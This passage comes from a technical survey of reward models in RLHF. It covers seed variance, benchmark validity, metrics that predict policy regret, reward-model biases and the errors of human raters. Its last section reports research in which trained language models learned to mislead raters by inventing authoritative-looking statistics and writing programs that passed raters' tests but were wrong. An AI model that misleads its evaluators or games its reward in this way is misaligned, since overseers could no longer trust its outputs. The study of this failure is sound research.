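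The training data may explain this. When the first policy trained for 8 million steps in total, nearly all the labelled behaviour was good running, whereas with 1 million steps the data covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. A fresh policy starts out running badly, and a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good runs may guide it poorly.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler task, where an agent moves around a grid with two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy stays inside, so the labels provide little information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes scores an outer cell higher than any inner cell. Some fresh policies then earned almost nothing, while others did better than the first policy. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models trained on resampled data, every fresh policy did at least as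 well as the first one. Individual reward models make large errors in the outer room, but they tend to make them in different cells.

These failures come from situations that the training data rarely contain, so they aren't evidence of a low correlation on the behaviour that produced the data. They are also less likely in ordinary RLHF, where the policy starts from the SFT model rather than from random parameters. But a team that reuses an old reward model to train a new language model is in a similar position to McKinney and colleagues.

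Ye and Benton later ran a test of this kind on language models by restarting from the base policy. The proxies that passed had learned from stories by both the base policy and trained policies, so they covered the start and the end of the restarted policy's training.

### Reward models that differ only in random seed

If the labels fully determined what a reward model learns, training runs with different random seeds would produce the same scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

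The 25 models had nearly the same held-out accuracy. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, it averaged 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. The reward models then each picked the best of $n$ responses from the SFT policy. The next table shows how often two of the largest models with different pretraining seeds picked the same response.

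| $n$ | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | 62% | 67% |
| 16 | 40% | 44% |
| 32 | 32% | 35% |

The low figures for large $n$ look alarming, but a big sample often contains several responses of similar quality, and small differences in score then decide the winner. The first row is more informative about correlation. If the scores of two reward models are jointly normal with a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$, they order a random pair of responses the same way with probability

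$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

The observed agreement corresponds to $\rho=0.77$ for summaries and 0.83 for dialogue.

The average scores lead to nearly the same conclusion. When one reward model picks the better of two summaries, the average score from a model with a different pretraining seed rises by 76% as much as the first model's own score. The figure is still 76% when the first model picks the best of 64. If the models disagreed mainly because of a few wildly overrated summaries, this percentage would fall as the number of summaries to choose from grew.

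So reward models trained with different seeds correlate only moderately with each other on the base policy, which limits how well they can correlate with the true reward. If many reward models have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average correlation with any other quantity is at most $\sqrt\rho$. This limit is 0.88 for summaries and 0.91 for dialogue. There is no corresponding lower limit, because reward models trained on the same labels can share mistakes, so a high correlation with the true reward is possible but not proven.

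The serious failures appeared during reinforcement learning. The reward models' rankings of the policy's responses agreed less with one another as training went on, particularly with a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge summarization policies trained on the smallest ones. Weakening the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the policies' average score from −0.97 to −0.40, but weakening it further to 0.01 lowered the score to −1.78.

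Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds gave better results than using one. At the largest model size, summaries chosen from 64 samples by the averaged reward beat the SFT policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 85% for a single reward model. But averaging can't remove an error that all five share. When a dialogue policy was trained on the averaged reward, the share of its responses written as lists rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. Held-out labels of this kind therefore contain little evidence about how accurately a reward model scores a policy that writes lists half the time.

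Eisenstein and colleagues could only compare reward models with other reward models. In Ono and colleagues' later experiments, accuracy against a stand-in true reward fell too. The growing disagreement between seeds therefore probably reflects real errors, not just equally good ways to read ambiguous labels.

### How well accuracy and correlation predict regret

Policy regret is the true reward that a developer loses by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied which measurements of a reward model predict it. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they computed the share of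 the possible improvement that the proxy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}},R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}},R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{true}}$ are the policies obtained by optimising the proxy and the true reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means no regret, and a negative value means $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is worse than the base policy.

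Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set, predicted this share fairly well. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

Wen and colleagues then compared other metrics, using five responses per prompt. The next table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the share of improvement.

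| Metric | Best-of-1,280 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, five responses per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The Pearson correlation here is computed for each prompt and then averaged, as in Ye and Benton's work. It predicted regret about as well as accuracy did. One likely reason is that the two metrics contain nearly the same information when scores are roughly normal. Wen and colleagues analyse a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. In that case, $r^2$ is the share of the proxy's gain that is real, with both rewards in the same units. They relate this share to accuracy numerically, but the arcsine formula above gives the exact relation. An accuracy of 80% implies $r=0.81$,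 so 65% of the proxy's gain is real.

Real reward models did not follow this relation. When one reward model served as the true reward, the true score hardly fell for any proxy as $n$ grew, but when another did, it fell noticeably for nearly all of them. Because these drops appeared as $n$ increased, they are failures that occur after the policy has moved. Given Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, we would expect imperfect prediction at such a large $n$.

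Stronger KL penalties seemed to make accuracy more informative. In a separate set of runs, accuracy's Spearman correlation with the outcome rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and was 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1.

For a fixed number of test responses, collecting more responses per prompt was usually better than adding prompts. A thousand responses make 500 comparisons if each prompt has two, but 2,000 if each prompt has five. The advantage shrank as the test set grew. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of noisy human comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-$n$ results, though each addition soon helped less. They made no clear difference for reinforcement learning.

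Definition 4.1 requires test responses from the base policy. Of the five sources of responses the researchers tried, the base policy gave the best predictions for reinforcement learning (0.65) and the worst for best-of-$n$ (0.64). Most of the differences were within about two standard deviations, so the choice of source may not matter much for ranking reward models as similar as these, which share an architecture and most of their labels. When the researchers trained reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted regret less well than it did across models of different sizes.

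### Reward errors that help

Accuracy and correlation both count every error against the reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors are harmless under policy gradient, the family of algorithms that RLHF normally uses, and that others speed up learning.

In the simplest case, there is one prompt and each response $y$ has its own adjustable score $z_y$, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Policy gradient changes the score at the rate

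$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(\tilde R(y)-J(\pi,\tilde R)\big).$$

A response becomes more likely if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average. The increase is also proportional to the response's current probability, so a common, mediocre response can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

One of their simulations starts with these five answers:

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
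|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | −1 |
| Three bad answers | 15% each | −1 | −1 |

The average true reward is 0. If we train on the true reward, the mediocre answer's score initially grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the best answer's at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and stays there for a long while. If we train on the proxy, which wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low reward, only the best answer is above average, so the policy moves straight to it.

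This proxy's correlation with the true reward is only 0.25 on the initial policy, yet training on the proxy reaches the best answer sooner than training on the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A low correlation on the initial policy is therefore not always a defect in the training signal.

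They sort errors by their effect:

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, since it can cause reward hacking |
| A common bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best | Harmful, since training can stall there |
| A response has the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the response is the best one |
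| A response that the policy almost never gives has the wrong score | Harmless |
| A common mediocre response has a low score | Can be helpful |

The fourth row seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues, for whom rare outputs are the main danger, because the two results assume different amounts of optimisation. A policy that fully maximises the proxy will find an overrated response however rare it was initially. Policy gradient learns mostly from responses the policy already gives, so it may not find that response in a limited time. Shang and colleagues' proof of harmlessness covers only responses whose initial probability is below a limit, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

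The theory covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, training on one can also raise the probability of the other, and the policy need not get stuck.

### Harm-aware accuracy

This analysis suggests a change to ranking accuracy. Ordinary accuracy requires the rejected response $y^-$ to score below the preferred response $y^+$. Harm-aware accuracy requires only that

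$$\tilde R(x,y^-)<\max\big\{\tilde R(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which Shang and colleagues estimate from ten samples. Suppose this average is 2 and the preferred response scores 0.5. A rejected response with a score of 1 is in the wrong order, but the metric ignores the error because training will push both responses down. A rejected response with a score of 3 counts as an error. The metric therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

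To test it, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward and labelled the test pairs. The next table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the increase in true reward. It also shows the shortfall, which is how much of the largest increase a developer would miss by picking the reward model that scores highest on the metric. All the figures are calculated from the published results for each reward model.

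| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Shortfall, accuracy | Shortfall, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improved the predictions for the two Llama models and made little difference for the others. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write, but this didn't consistently help.

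The effect of one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, depended heavily on the policy. Its accuracy was 82.8%, close to the middle of the group. For OLMo, it produced the largest increase in true reward of the 13 reward models. For Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while each of the others raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure, since it was 85.0% for Llama and 85.4% for OLMo.

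Of these experiments, this one is the most likely to involve a language reward model that passes a held-out test but has a low correlation on the base policy. However, the test pairs came from the UltraFeedback dataset, not the Llama model, so the accuracy is little evidence of how well the reward model scores the Llama model's own responses. The reward model could have been inaccurate on those responses from the start, or it could have become inaccurate only once training had changed them. Scoring a sample of the original Llama model's responses with both InternLM2 and ArmoRM would show which of these happened.

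## Benchmark studies of released reward models

Many developers choose a released reward model by its score on a public benchmark. The score measures how well the reward model generalises to the benchmark's responses, which mostly come from a mixture of other models rather than the developer's own base policy.

### Accuracy depends on the test

The accuracies below are percentages from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), *Skill-RM* (2026), *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Guessing would score 25% on RewardBench 2, where most items have four responses, and 50% on the other benchmarks.

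| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 |

The reward models have nearly the same scores on RewardBench, the oldest of these tests, and the lowest-scoring model there does better than the two above it on every other test. Some RewardBench scores may also be inflated, because the training data for an earlier Skywork reward model contained 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. A later version removed them.

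An average score doesn't show where a reward model is weak. On RewardBench 2, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 96.7% on safety for Skywork's reward model but only 64.1% on following precise instructions. A method that scores responses against written criteria reached 81.9% on those instructions.

### What agreement between labellers limits

Accuracy on human votes is much lower. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that includes a sample of 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 strong models. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes that weren't ties, and the best combination of prompted language models matched 68.6%.

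For comparison, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. It is tempting to treat this as the highest accuracy a reward model could reach, but the real ceiling is usually higher. If 80% of labellers prefer one response, two random labellers agree 68% of the time, while a reward model that always predicts the favourite is right 80% of the time. In general, if labellers agree at a rate of $a$, then

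$$a\ \le\ \text{highest possible accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore implies a ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. The ceiling is 72.6% if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if every pair is equally uncertain. It applies only to those labellers and pairs. Tests with checkable answers, such as most of RewardBench 2, don't have this kind of ceiling.

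Agreement doesn't limit a reward model's correlation with the labellers' average judgement either. Suppose the reward model's scores, the average judgement and each labeller's error are jointly normal within prompts. If the reward model matches a share $p$ of single labels, the arcsine formula for ranking agreement gives

$$r=\frac{\sin\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big)}{\sqrt{\sin\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)}} .$$

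The numerator is the correlation with one labeller's perception of quality, and the denominator corrects for that labeller's noise. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of their training labellers' choices, which gives a within-prompt correlation of about 0.80. This is a reasonable estimate for the case Laidlaw and colleagues describe, because most of those comparisons involved outputs of supervised policies. The estimate doesn't correct for any bias the labellers shared.

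The same estimate for Athene-RM-70B depends on how often Chatbot Arena users agree with each other, which PPE doesn't measure. The correlation would be 0.62 if they agreed as often as InstructGPT's labellers, and 0.74 if they agreed only 65% of the time.

### Telling apart responses from the same model

PPE also has a test that comes closer to Definition 4.1, because all the responses to a prompt come from the same model. Four chatbots each wrote 32 responses to prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The reward models then had to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one.

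Athene-RM-70B had the highest average accuracy, at 69%. InternLM2-20B-Reward, which scores 90.2% on RewardBench, scored 63%. If scores are normally distributed within both the correct and the incorrect responses, and half the responses are correct, these accuracies imply within-prompt correlations with correctness of about 0.33 and 0.23. Both correlations are high enough to guarantee that best-of-2 sampling helps, but not that best-of-4 does.

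On a set of programming problems, InternLM2-7B-Reward gave the correct program the higher score only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its scores may therefore correlate negatively with correctness on these problems even before any optimisation. A baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably gives longer responses higher scores, was right 31% of the time, so the correct programs were probably shorter, and a bias towards length might explain the reward model's poor result. This shows the risk of applying a released reward model to other chatbots. It doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues, whose argument covers reward models trained on the base policy's own outputs.

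### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. The researchers used a different method in each area to label responses good or bad. Programs checked precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, and people verified the mathematics and safety items.

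Each question in one group has many correct answers, as when the model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It earns further credit if the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

The four-response format partly explains why scores are about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. A reward model misses an item if it scores any bad response above the good one. The best reward model scored 66.3% on precise instructions, so it could have ranked anywhere from 66% to 89% of the individual pairs of good and bad responses correctly.

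The researchers also checked whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised model, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. A reward model's average result across seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. In counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) found a weaker rank correlation of 0.63, which was not quite statistically significant.

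Malik and colleagues also sampled responses from stronger models, but more of the 16 responses were then correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less. A reward model that works well on a weak SFT model may therefore be less useful for a strong one.

### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The link to reinforcement learning performance is much weaker. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

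| Reward model's starting point and training data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct, with Tulu data | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu, with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

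In the published results, excluding reward models with flipped preferences, the RewardBench 2 score has a correlation of 0.66 with the best-of-16 result but −0.72 with the PPO result. The reward models that scored highest on the benchmark gave the worst results in reinforcement learning. Within the first row, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 led to almost identical policies.

The reward models that started from Llama Instruct picked the best responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the base policy in the PPO runs. Their correlation with the true reward on that policy's outputs is therefore unlikely to have been lower than that of the other reward models. Their weakness probably appeared after training had changed the policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the PPO runs and the best-of-16 tests used different prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and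 found the same gap.

One possible cause is that reward models slightly favour the style of the model they started from. Malik and colleagues scored eight models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked responses from their own model family higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards unfamiliar phrasing without improving its answers.

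In one case in the last row, the correlation seems to have changed sign. One reward model chose the good response on only 6.1% of the RewardBench 2 items, far below chance, and PPO lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

### What "in distribution" means for pooled data

Preference datasets often mix responses from many models. In the Tulu dataset, GPT-4o labelled about 270,000 comparisons between responses from a wide range of models. Skywork's dataset contains 80,000 comparisons selected from public datasets. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs from two public datasets and two DeepSeek models, then used it to train new policies that started from Qwen3.

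Each of these reward models can generalise well to new responses from the pool's distribution, but a low error there limits the error on a new policy's responses only to the extent that the pool contains similar ones. If 2% of the pool resembles the new policy's responses, the reward model's average squared error on them could be 50 times its average on the pool. The data for the nine reward models in the table's first row did include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so they come closest to meeting the matching premise, and all nine improved the policy.

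Importance-weighted refitting gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the new policy's responses. It is harder with pooled data because it requires the probability that each original model assigned to its response.

Developers have more control over prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse. They therefore reused prompts from the reward model's own dataset, but left out the mathematics prompts, which had lowered the score on a competition test by 2% in early runs.

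### Which measurements predict human preference

To find out which measurements of a reward model matter in practice, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine released reward models. The chatbot wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that the reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and another, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use reinforcement learning, and put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

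The original chatbot had an Arena score of 1178. Five of the trained versions scored higher, between 1189 and 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, which is not clearly different from the original. The best version would beat the original in about 55% of votes. All nine reward models had been chosen partly for their strong RewardBench results, but among them a higher RewardBench score was associated with a worse chatbot.

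Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final scores. Row-wise Pearson correlation was a weaker predictor. For each of the 20 models in the PPE data, it correlates the model's win rates against the others as judged by the reward model with those as judged by people. Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare overall rankings of the 20 models, had almost no predictive value.

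All of these measures differ from the correlation in Definition 4.1, which compares individual responses. Win rates average over many prompts, so mistakes on individual prompts can cancel. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a reward model also prefers A on 60% of prompts but chooses them at random. Its win rate is exactly right, but it agrees with people on only 52% of prompts. Poor predictions from these aggregate measures therefore aren't evidence that the within-prompt correlation also predicts poorly. In the study by Wen and colleagues, that correlation predicted regret about as well as accuracy did.

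The best predictor Frick and colleagues found was a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any area. But they tested only nine reward models, which gives that correlation a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.96, and they had tried many measures.

Other benchmarks also predict training results unevenly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) found that, for reward models that write out their reasoning, accuracy predicted RLHF results poorly. A score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with those results on one dataset. A reward model may reach the right verdict for a reason that no longer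 holds when the policy changes.

### Larger reward models

Using a larger reward model seems to help with this problem. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same data. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 92.0% to 95.2%, but size had a much larger effect when they used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. They measured chat quality with ArenaHard, a benchmark that can adjust for style.

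With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard result was much worse after the adjustment. With the 72B model, response lengths were much more stable, the adjusted result was the best of all, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher than with the 7B model. Training with smaller reward models required a KL penalty and rescaled rewards to stay stable, but training with the 72B model required neither.

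Even the 72B model had a weakness with exact constraints. After RLHF, an 8B policy's ArenaHard score rose from 70.0 to 90.1, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey constraints such as word limits, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a conflict between human preferences and strict constraints. A later training stage that used a program to check constraints raised the IFEval score above its original 70.8. The best reward model on RewardBench 2 also has its lowest score on precise instructions.

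### Biases that persist in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five released reward models for specific biases. The results here are for three of them: a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, an older one called DeBERTa, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

| Test | Skywork | Allen Institute | DeBERTa |
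|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a concise correct answer to a wrong one | 75% | 81% | 50% |
| Prefers a verbose correct answer to a wrong one | 68% | 56% | 84% |
| Loss of accuracy when the correct answer sounds unsure | 27 points | 23 points | 9 points |
| Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion | 31% | 58% | 63% |

DeBERTa has the familiar preference for long answers. The newer models prefer short ones, perhaps because their developers overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length. To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer and compared it with a confident wrong one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across all five reward models.

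The researchers tested agreement with users only on questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. On these questions, a user's wrong suggestion changed the reward model's preference in 24% to 63% of cases. The reward models also preferred some answer positions in multiple-choice questions, and scored text higher or lower if it resembled particular language models' writing.

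A benchmark score may not reveal such biases. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal representation that corresponds to expressing uncertainty, and removed it. This greatly reduced the bias, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

### Whether these biases matter before optimisation

Length has little effect on the scores of ordinary outputs. When a small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, the within-prompt correlation between score and length was 0.13 for the Skywork model, −0.06 for the Allen Institute's and 0.17 for DeBERTa. If a feature is unrelated to the true reward and has a correlation of $\rho$ with the score, removing it multiplies $r$, the correlation between score and true reward, by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If length is such a feature, removing it would raise $r$ by only about 1.4% for DeBERTa, and by less for the other two.

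Best-of-64 results on mathematics problems support the same conclusion. Removing the length bias changed the accuracy of the four newer reward models by at most 0.2 points, though it raised DeBERTa's from 32.8% to 36.4%. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when Fein and colleagues pooled all prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. Most of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences between prompts, which can't affect single-turn RLHF.

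Length matters more under heavy optimisation, because a policy can write much longer responses than the base policy normally does, as NVIDIA's policy did with the 7B reward model. The same may be true of style. On a mixture of responses from 24 models, correlations between scores and resemblance to a particular model's writing reached 0.37. A single base policy's responses vary less in style, so style probably affects its $r$ less, but training can move the policy towards the favoured style.

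The bias against uncertainty might raise $r$ at first. If the base policy mostly sounds unsure when it is wrong, penalising doubt helps the reward model score wrong answers lower. Training then makes the policy sound confident whether or not it is right, so the penalty no longer helps separate wrong answers from right ones.

Rewarding agreement with the user can lower $r$ before any optimisation, but only on prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer. If the base policy gives the correct answer and the suggested one equally often, and the gaps between their scores are all the same size, then on questions the reward model would otherwise get right, the suggestion lowers the within-prompt correlation from 1 to 0.38 for the Skywork model and to −0.17 for the Allen Institute's. A developer who measured $r$ over all prompts could easily miss this drop, because such prompts may be a small share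 of the total.

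## Studies of human raters and of user feedback in a deployed chatbot

To test whether labels reflect the true reward, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the raters, such as whether an answer is correct or how a user behaves afterwards. It also matters which policy produced the outputs. The correlation in Definition 4.1 falls if raters misjudge the base policy's outputs, but it can be high and optimisation can still fail if they only start to make mistakes once a policy has learned to please them.

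### Factual errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material had much smaller effects.

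Those effects cover only the errors that crowdworkers noticed, and a second experiment suggests that crowdworkers noticed few of the errors present. The researchers had five models write normally, cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. The table below excludes refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
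|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers' sample is typical, crowdworkers caught at most about 21% of the factually wrong outputs when the models wrote normally, and at most 9% when the models wrote assertively. They missed the rest despite instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They also agreed fairly well with one another about which outputs contained factual errors, so repeated ratings would not have revealed most of the problem.

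The row without an instruction is closest to the proxy criterion, because it covers the models' ordinary outputs. Judging by the assertive row, raters might report fewer errors if training made a policy more assertive, whether or not there were fewer. It is less certain that the assertive outputs contained more errors, because the researchers' percentages correspond to 6 of 48, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57 outputs, and differences between such small samples could be due to chance.

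Quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the outputs seemed, but this doesn't prove that raters reward assertiveness, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The study doesn't report a correlation between quality scores and factual accuracy, but its results suggest that crowdworkers' labels contain little information about accuracy. The labels could still correlate positively with a true reward that also includes relevance, formatting and willingness to answer.

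### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured raters' errors on a base policy and on the policy they trained from it. In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The raters judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing which policy had produced them.

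The researchers used three training rewards. For question answering, they used one reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments on the same task and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated their raters, who usually ran two or three simple tests. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise.

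| Training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | Approximate correlation with correctness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 0.14, −0.17 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 0.18, 0.04 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 0.37, 0.09 |

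The correlations are estimates calculated as 1 minus twice the error rate, not figures from the study. This formula is approximately correct if half of the outputs are correct and raters approve about half.

On the base policy's outputs, raters did better than chance in every case, but only slightly better than chance on the questions. They had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so labellers with more time would probably do better. For programs, Wen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.49 between ratings and correctness and 0.63 between raters, without separate figures for the two models. If each rater's deviations from the average judgement are independent noise, the average judgement's correlation with correctness is 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62. A reward model that learned the average judgement perfectly would have the same correlation.

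Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but correctness barely improved. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters judged its answers less accurately than chance. The researchers measured the rise in accepted errors only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so harder questions don't explain it. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

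The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing authoritative-looking statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The base policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its errors were easier to spot.

As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness. Their correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused most of the damage.

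Any program that passes all the tests also passes the two easiest, so the programming reward must correlate positively with correctness on the base policy's programs, as long as some are correct and some fail the easy tests. If 30% of the programs were correct and 50% passed the two easiest tests, the correlation would be 0.65. This reward therefore satisfies Definition 4.1, yet optimising it mostly produced programs that looked correct. Under Definition 4.2 this isn't reward hacking, because correctness did not fall below the base policy's level.

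The question-answering results are a weaker test of Laidlaw and colleagues' argument because neither reward model learned from the base policy's outputs. The task-specific model learned from arguments by people and GPT-4, and the other learned from responses by the chatbots on Chatbot Arena.

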